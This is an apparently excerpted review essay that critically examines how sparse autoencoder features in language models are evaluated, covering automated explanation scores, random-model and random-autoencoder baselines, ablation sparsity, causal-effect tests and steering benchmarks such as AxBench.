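Descriptions in ordinary English can express far more than token patterns. Gao and colleagues used a language model to write such descriptions for 400 randomly chosen latents from each of their GPT-2 small autoencoders, then scored them. They report that "it is hard to read off trends" in the results, although the scores partly distinguished the region with dense latents. The sample was probably big enough to reveal a large effect of autoencoder size. If scores varied between latents with a standard deviation of 0.2, for illustration, an average over 400 would have a standard error of 0.01.

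The claim that explainability improves with size therefore rests on token patterns in GPT-2 small. For GPT-4, the team's only evidence was its own reading of examples. It found latents that fire on the same concept in several languages, or on technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But the passages that activate a latent most strongly tend to make it look more coherent than it is, so a random sample of its activations is a better guide. The team writes that a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic", meaning they didn't clearly fit a single concept. It thought more latents, more training and better techniques might fix this.

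Karvonen and colleagues later did find a trend in this kind of score, reporting "clear returns to increasing width" on SAEBench's automated interpretability metric. GPT-4o-mini first describes a latent from passages with the activating tokens marked. It then predicts which passages in a new, shuffled set activate the latent, where some of the passages do and others were chosen at random.

Random passages are easy negatives, however, so the problem with "stop" returns. In a test with 50 activating passages and 50 random ones of 128 tokens each, "stop" would appear in fewer than one of the random passages on average, at the frequency assumed above. A judge who relied on the description "stop" would classify about 99 of the 100 passages correctly, although the description's true precision is 0.1. The test gets easier as latents become rarer and more specific, so wider autoencoders have an advantage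 even if their features are no better. Passages that contain "stop" but not "don't stop" would make a much better test.

### The same scores on a random language model

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explainable latents reflect anything that the language model has learned. The team trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four variants of those models. The first variant had the random weights the model starts with before training. In the second and third, the team replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The fourth, a negative control, kept the trained weights but received fresh random noise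 as the embedding of each token, so even repeated tokens had different embeddings.

The team sampled 100 latents per autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe them. The scoring model then received passages with certain tokens marked and predicted from the description whether those were the tokens that activated the latent. Trained and random models scored similarly in many settings, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was clearer at the smallest model sizes and narrowed at larger ones.

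The latents suggest why. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one fired on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". A random network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for it. "The word papers" then correctly describes when the second latent fires. The noise control removes this consistency, and the scores fall sharply.

Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random models. In the random models, latents that fired on more varied tokens were harder to explain. Some latents in the trained models fired on varied tokens and still had accurate descriptions. An average score hides these latents, which are the best candidates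 for learned features.

The study shows that a high average score alone doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found learned features. It doesn't show that autoencoders trained on real models find only single words, a reading Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. The study has only a little evidence about size, and it doesn't suggest that these scores reliably rise with width. On Pythia-160M, the metrics stayed stable between about 12,000 and 98,000 latents. On Pythia-1B, autoencoders with about 4,000 latents and $k=4$ reconstructed much worse than ones with 131,000 latents and $k=32$, but had similar interpretability scores. In that comparison, the smaller $k$ may have made up for having fewer latents.

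In response to this study, Karvonen and colleagues ran their benchmark on autoencoders for the trained and the randomly initialized Pythia-1B. The trained model's autoencoders generally scored significantly higher on everything except targeted probe perturbation, so a broad set of metrics can usually distinguish the two models. This is weaker evidence that the autoencoders are responsible for the difference, because a random model contains less information to find, and even ordinary linear probes do much worse on it. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that most of their metrics are for comparing autoencoders on the same model. Heap and colleagues found that models with re-randomized weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model at initialization did, so initialization is probably the easier baseline to beat.

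### A partly random autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and autoencoders of 73,728 latents, and compared full training with three restricted versions:

- a frozen decoder, where the directions that latents write stay at their random starting values;
- a soft-frozen decoder, where each written direction may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value;
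- a frozen encoder, where the directions that latents read stay random and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 200 latents from each autoencoder, then used each description to distinguish 50 passages that activated the latent from 50 random ones. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. With BatchTopK, a variant that applies the TopK limit across a batch of tokens, the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90 and the one with a soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

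A description has to predict when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, and both versions with a restricted decoder had a fully trained encoder. Their high scores show that explainable firing is weak evidence that the model uses the direction a latent writes. The frozen-encoder result suggests that random firing patterns are usually less explainable.

A soft-frozen direction is also less random than the name suggests. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to that starting point. Its similarity to a true feature could therefore reach about 0.6, while the best of 73,728 random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions would reach about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which cuts the learned component to about 0.3. One-latent probing accuracy fell only from 0.66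 to 0.64, and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68, but they did not report interpretability scores at that limit.

The headline comparison also covers probing and causal editing. On probing, the random baselines reached 0.69, against 0.72 for full training. Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering the others. There the baselines reached 0.73, against 0.72 for full training. These scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing. Across 30 comparisons on two language models, with three runs each, full training was significantly better in 21 for probing and 20 for editing. The baselines come uncomfortably close, but "match" is too strong a word for the results as a whole.

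The pattern also held for TopK, the activation function in the OpenAI study, although TopK had done best in a separate test on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and three rival designs recovered almost none. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43%, mostly the common ones, and the others recovered 7–9%. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage doesn't carry over to real activations. But the advantage may carry over and the benchmarks may be too insensitive to detect it. That would fit their description of the work as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on autoencoders.

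None of these experiments compared the interpretability scores of random baselines at different widths. Researchers could test whether explainability improves with size by training a frozen-encoder baseline at each width and checking whether the gap in score between it and a fully trained autoencoder grows.

### Which latents, which describer, which baseline

Scores also depend on which latents researchers pick and which language model describes them. In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that, as a result, a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they tested. TopK autoencoders typically rebuild this direction from several dozen latents that differ from one training run to the next.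 These make up only about 1% of live latents, but in the most affected models they dominate the list of latents whose removal does the most damage.

Delisle and Tan trained new autoencoders with that direction removed from the input and compared descriptions of the 100 most important latents in each. Interpretability scores rose clearly in five of eight models, rose slightly in one and fell in two. On Pythia-1.4B, the AUC went from 0.55 to 0.73 when a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and a Mistral model did the scoring. When the two models swapped roles, it went from 0.67 to 0.74. The swap alone changed the original autoencoder's AUC by 0.12.

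The dominant direction is unlikely to have distorted OpenAI's results much, because Gao and colleagues centered and normalized every activation before training. Delisle and Tan found that in OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction is 10.9 times the overall unexplained share in the original activation space, but only 1.03 times in the normalized space. If the problem latents were as common in OpenAI's autoencoders as in the other models, a random sample of 400 latents would contain only about four of them.

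Research on neurons raises a different doubt, about the baseline used to judge autoencoders. On probe loss and ablation sparsity, Gao and colleagues compared latents with single channels of the residual stream. These channels are a weak baseline because each layer reads the stream through matrices that can mix all the channels, and little in training encourages any one channel to have its own meaning. A neuron inside a layer is a more natural unit because it applies a nonlinear function to its own input.

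In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team also removed neurons and replaced their strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that the 2023 OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative extremes separately. Cammarata credits both better tools and newer models for the increase, but presents the argument as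 a working hypothesis and notes that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

These figures are not directly comparable with scores for autoencoder latents, since the models, describers and tests all differ. The 95% also comes from a test against random text, which a description as broad as "stop" could pass. But if many neurons have accurate short descriptions, an autoencoder needs to do more than outperform residual-stream channels to justify its use. A fair comparison would describe the latents and neurons of one model by the same method, and test the descriptions on near misses as well as random text.

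## Ablation sparsity: does removing one latent change few outputs?

Probe loss and explanations both concern when a latent is active, but neither shows that the language model uses it. Researchers can test this by ablation, which means setting the latent to zero, running the rest of the model and seeing what changes. Gao and colleagues start from a hypothesis that Chris Olah and others at Anthropic had discussed. If a model's computation is sparse, a natural feature should have sparse effects as well as sparse activations, so removing it should change the scores of only a few output tokens.

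Some latents in GPT-2 small seem to change few outputs when removed. One fires on text inside quotation marks and promotes tokens that close the quotation. Another fires when an unexpected token breaks a repeating pattern, and it promotes further breaks.

### Counting the affected outputs

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Gao and colleagues zero one active latent at one token of a text and record how all $V$ logits change at $T=16$ positions, at that token or later. At each position they subtract the median change, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were. The remaining changes form a vector $\delta$ with $V \times T$ entries, and the score is

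$$S = \frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{VT}\cdot\frac{\left(\sum_j |\delta_j|\right)^2}{\sum_j \delta_j^2}.$$

The squared ratio is an effective number of affected outputs, so lower values mean sparser effects. If $m$ logits change by the same amount $a$ and the rest don't change, it equals $(ma)^2/(ma^2)$, which is exactly $m$. If the changes are drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average size is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and their average square is $\sigma^2$. The effective number is then a fraction $2/\pi$ of all the logits, a score of about 64%, however large the changes are.

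### Results on GPT-2 small

Removing a latent gave a score of 10–14%, where lower means sparser effects. Removing a channel of the residual stream gave 60%, hardly better than random. Effects became sparser as $n$ grew, and also as $k$ grew, until the trend with $k$ reversed at $k=512$.

The latents' effects are sparse only compared with those of the channels, although Gao and colleagues call them "sparse in an absolute sense". GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so 10–14% is equivalent to roughly 5,000 to 7,000 tokens changing equally at every position.

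An effective number can also mislead in the other direction, because many tiny changes can raise it a lot. Suppose that at one position a single logit changes by 1, while all the others change at random with a standard deviation of 0.002. The large change accounts for over 80% of the total squared change, yet the effective number is about 5,500, or 11% of the vocabulary. A score in the reported range could therefore come from a latent with one clear effect and a little background noise, or from one that substantially changes the logits of thousands of tokens.

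The score also depends on both how many vocabulary tokens are affected and how long the effect lasts. A latent whose effects were random across the vocabulary but lasted for only three of the 16 positions would score 12%. A score of 60% requires effects spread over the equivalent of at least about ten positions. Part of the gap between latents and channels could therefore come from a difference in duration. Reporting the score separately for each position would show whether it does.

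The only evidence that effects get sparser as $n$ grows is a chart with a short caption, and the text gives no separate figures for different sizes. If the range of 10–14% covers most of the chart, the differences between autoencoders are small compared with their distance from the channels. In the trend's favor, larger autoencoders don't automatically score better on this metric. Probe loss takes the best of $n$ latents, so having more latents to choose from can lower it, but this score describes typical active latents, and random directions should score near 64% at any width.

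No one appears to have published a replication of this metric or of its trend with $n$. SAEBench's closest tests, SCR and TPP, also remove latents, but they measure effects on trained classifiers and did badly in Chanin's audit.

### Dense latents and the choice of k

The reversal at $k=512$ may occur because, as $k$ approaches the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well by learning the directions in which they vary most and using those directions on a large share of tokens. Gao and colleagues checked for this by measuring how often the 768 most active latents fire. Dense latents began to appear around $k=256$ and were much more common at $k=512$, where reconstruction error also became far less sensitive to $n$.

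Even the sparser autoencoders contain a few dense latents, some of which recur across autoencoders. The two densest track position in the text. One is active on about 40% of tokens and fires more often later in the context, while the other is active on about 35% and fires more often earlier. Another latent, active on about 20% of tokens, responds most strongly to repetitive sequences, but a random sample of its activations usually looks unrelated.

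Below $k=512$, raising $k$ improves ablation sparsity and, up to a point, probe loss, but worsens the N2G scores, which measure explanations based on token patterns. This may be because N2G is biased towards latents tied to particular words. It may also be that when few latents can be active, each must stand for a larger mixture of properties, so removing one disturbs more outputs. Gao and colleagues test neither explanation. Since the three measures respond differently to $k$, they are not versions of the same test, which makes their agreement about $n$ more informative.

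### Should a good feature have few effects?

The hypothesis is plausible for a latent that promotes closing quotation marks, but much less so for one that controls how confident the model is. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes two latents in Gemma 2 2B that write in opposite directions and whose combined activation correlates strongly with the entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its predictions. Removing one of them had an unusually large effect on entropy. A change in overall confidence can shift logits across the whole vocabulary, so such a latent would score poorly on ablation sparsity even though its role is clear. The same study found latents that promote or suppress tokens beginning with a given letter, another simple function that affects many tokens.

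*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang and Chatterjee, 2026) provides more systematic evidence by removing the same latent in many contexts and comparing the resulting logit changes. It distinguishes value-like latents, tied to static information such as facts, from pointer-like latents, which take part in operations that depend on context. Removing value-like latents more often had structured effects, though usually along several directions, while removing pointer-like latents mostly had diffuse effects. On this evidence, a test that rewards sparse effects favors latents tied to stored facts over those involved in operations. Few latents of either kind had one consistent effect across contexts. The 2024 metric cannot detect this inconsistency because it scores each removal separately, so a latent that changes a different three tokens each time could score as well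 as one that always changes the same three.

A serious alternative explanation for the trend with $n$ is that larger autoencoders learn latents that are too narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that larger autoencoders may learn narrow combinations of concepts to improve sparsity, as well as concepts that smaller ones missed. For example, an autoencoder might replace separate latents for French and for legal prose with one for French legal prose. The combined latent would probably promote fewer tokens than the French one did, so ablation sparsity would improve even though the autoencoder separated the two properties less well.

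The most extreme case is a latent that responds to a single token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that removing such latents lowered the logit of their target token in all eight combinations of model and autoencoder tested. These latents clearly affect the output, but an autoencoder full of them would mostly list words rather than show the model's concepts. The same study found that removals in early layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption downstream as removals in late layers. An early change has more layers in which to spread, so scores from different layers are hard to compare.

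### What single ablations miss

Zeroing one latent shows what changes when everything else stays in place. If two latents both promote a closing quotation mark and either is enough, removing one changes little unless the other is removed too. Feature absorption can also hide a latent's role, since removing the general "begins with S" latent has no effect on "short" if the latent for that word has absorbed its role. *A is for Absorption* (2024) therefore tests individual latents on a defined task, by measuring how far the logit of the correct first letter falls relative to the average of the other letters. This shows whether removing a latent has the expected effect, which the number of affected outputs can't show.

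Removing latents together can also expose side effects. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares standard autoencoders with a design that scores latents by an activation's direction and ignores its length. The study removes sets of latents chosen for a class and separates the intended change in the logits from the unintended change. The standard autoencoder caused more unintended change. The study attributes this to latents that depend on the activation's length, whose diffuse effects showed up when they were removed as a set.

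A latent's measured effect also depends on the token where it is measured. Researchers usually choose the token where the latent fires most strongly, which can differ between autoencoders. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights, so that each latent had a counterpart in the others. Differences between autoencoders in a latent's measured effect made up 7.6% and 11.9% of the variance in two comparisons, and fell to nearly zero when Noël measured every autoencoder at the same token. Gao and colleagues zero the latents that are active at a given token, so they don't need to find where each latent fires most strongly. But they don't specify how they chose the tokens, or whether they used the same ones for every autoencoder.

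### Does a good detector have the expected effect?

If latents were the model's own units of computation, knowing what a latent responds to should help predict the effect of removing it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with one autoencoder for each. Their tasks included recalling capitals, addition and working out which person in a sentence received an object.

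For each selected latent, they fitted a linear probe that relates the latent's direction at the last token of the prompt to the log-probability of the correct answer. The probe's slope predicts how much the answer should change if the latent is set to zero. They took a second prediction from the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the activation, and then removed the latent to test both. When the removal had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in only 17–35%.

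Agreement can fall below the 50% expected from a coin toss without the probes usually pointing the wrong way, because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a disagreement. Many of the selected latents never fire at the last token, the only place the probe reads. This is the main reason that, for about a third of the latents on GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the gradient predicted a non-negligible effect and the probe predicted almost none. A probe that covered more of the prompt eliminated most of these misses but still overstated the effects overall.

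In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that the selection method ranked first barely changed that probability. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter the size. The team picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it only illustrates the gap.

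These probes predict the model's answer, whereas probe loss uses labels for a concept in the text, so the mismatch rates are not error rates for probe loss. The study also measures the effect on one answer and doesn't compare autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. It does show that a strong association is poor evidence of a particular causal effect. Successful interventions should also be interpreted cautiously, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones on causal editing.

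### Steering and AxBench

In steering, the reverse of ablation, researchers strengthen a latent to push the model's output towards a concept. In a related edit, Gao and colleagues held a profanity latent in GPT-2 small at negative values, which significantly reduced profanity. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with autoencoders to steering with simpler methods, using lists of 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

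A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. A separate test used AUC to measure how well each method detected the concept in text.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
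| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its existing description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, finds a direction by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat the latents on both tests. The last two rows, which matter more for feature quality, show that choosing latents with labeled examples made them far better detectors but slightly worse at steering. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the latents' poor result to the automatic descriptions, which often name particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

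Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reply that AxBench used the wrong latents. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain tokens, from output features, which promote certain tokens, and find that few latents do both well. Early layers contain mostly input features, and late layers mostly output features. Discarding latents with little effect on the expected output tokens raised their scores on Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 and 0.387 at the two layers to 0.546 and 0.470. They claim a two- to threefold improvement by comparing these with AxBench's scores of 0.191 and 0.140, but much of that gain came from other differences in procedure, since their scores were already higher before filtering. Filtering also leaves out the concepts whose latents steer badly. Prompting scored above 1.07 at both layers.

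In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabeled latents by matching their activity to the tags that users give to Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. Latents labeled from several of the forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting. Removing the filter for causal effect made only a modest difference, so latents chosen mainly for matching a concept often did influence it. This is more encouraging than the AxBench result, but Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches per forum, and the LoRA score was measured on AxBench's original concepts. The new labels also made prompting work better, which suggests that the new concepts were easier.

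They also found that autoencoders with more active latents per token steered about as well as very sparse ones, whereas in earlier work the link between interpretability and steering was strongest in the sparse ones. Neither AxBench nor these two replies compared autoencoders of different widths on the same concepts, so the steering results don't show whether larger autoencoders have latents with more useful effects.
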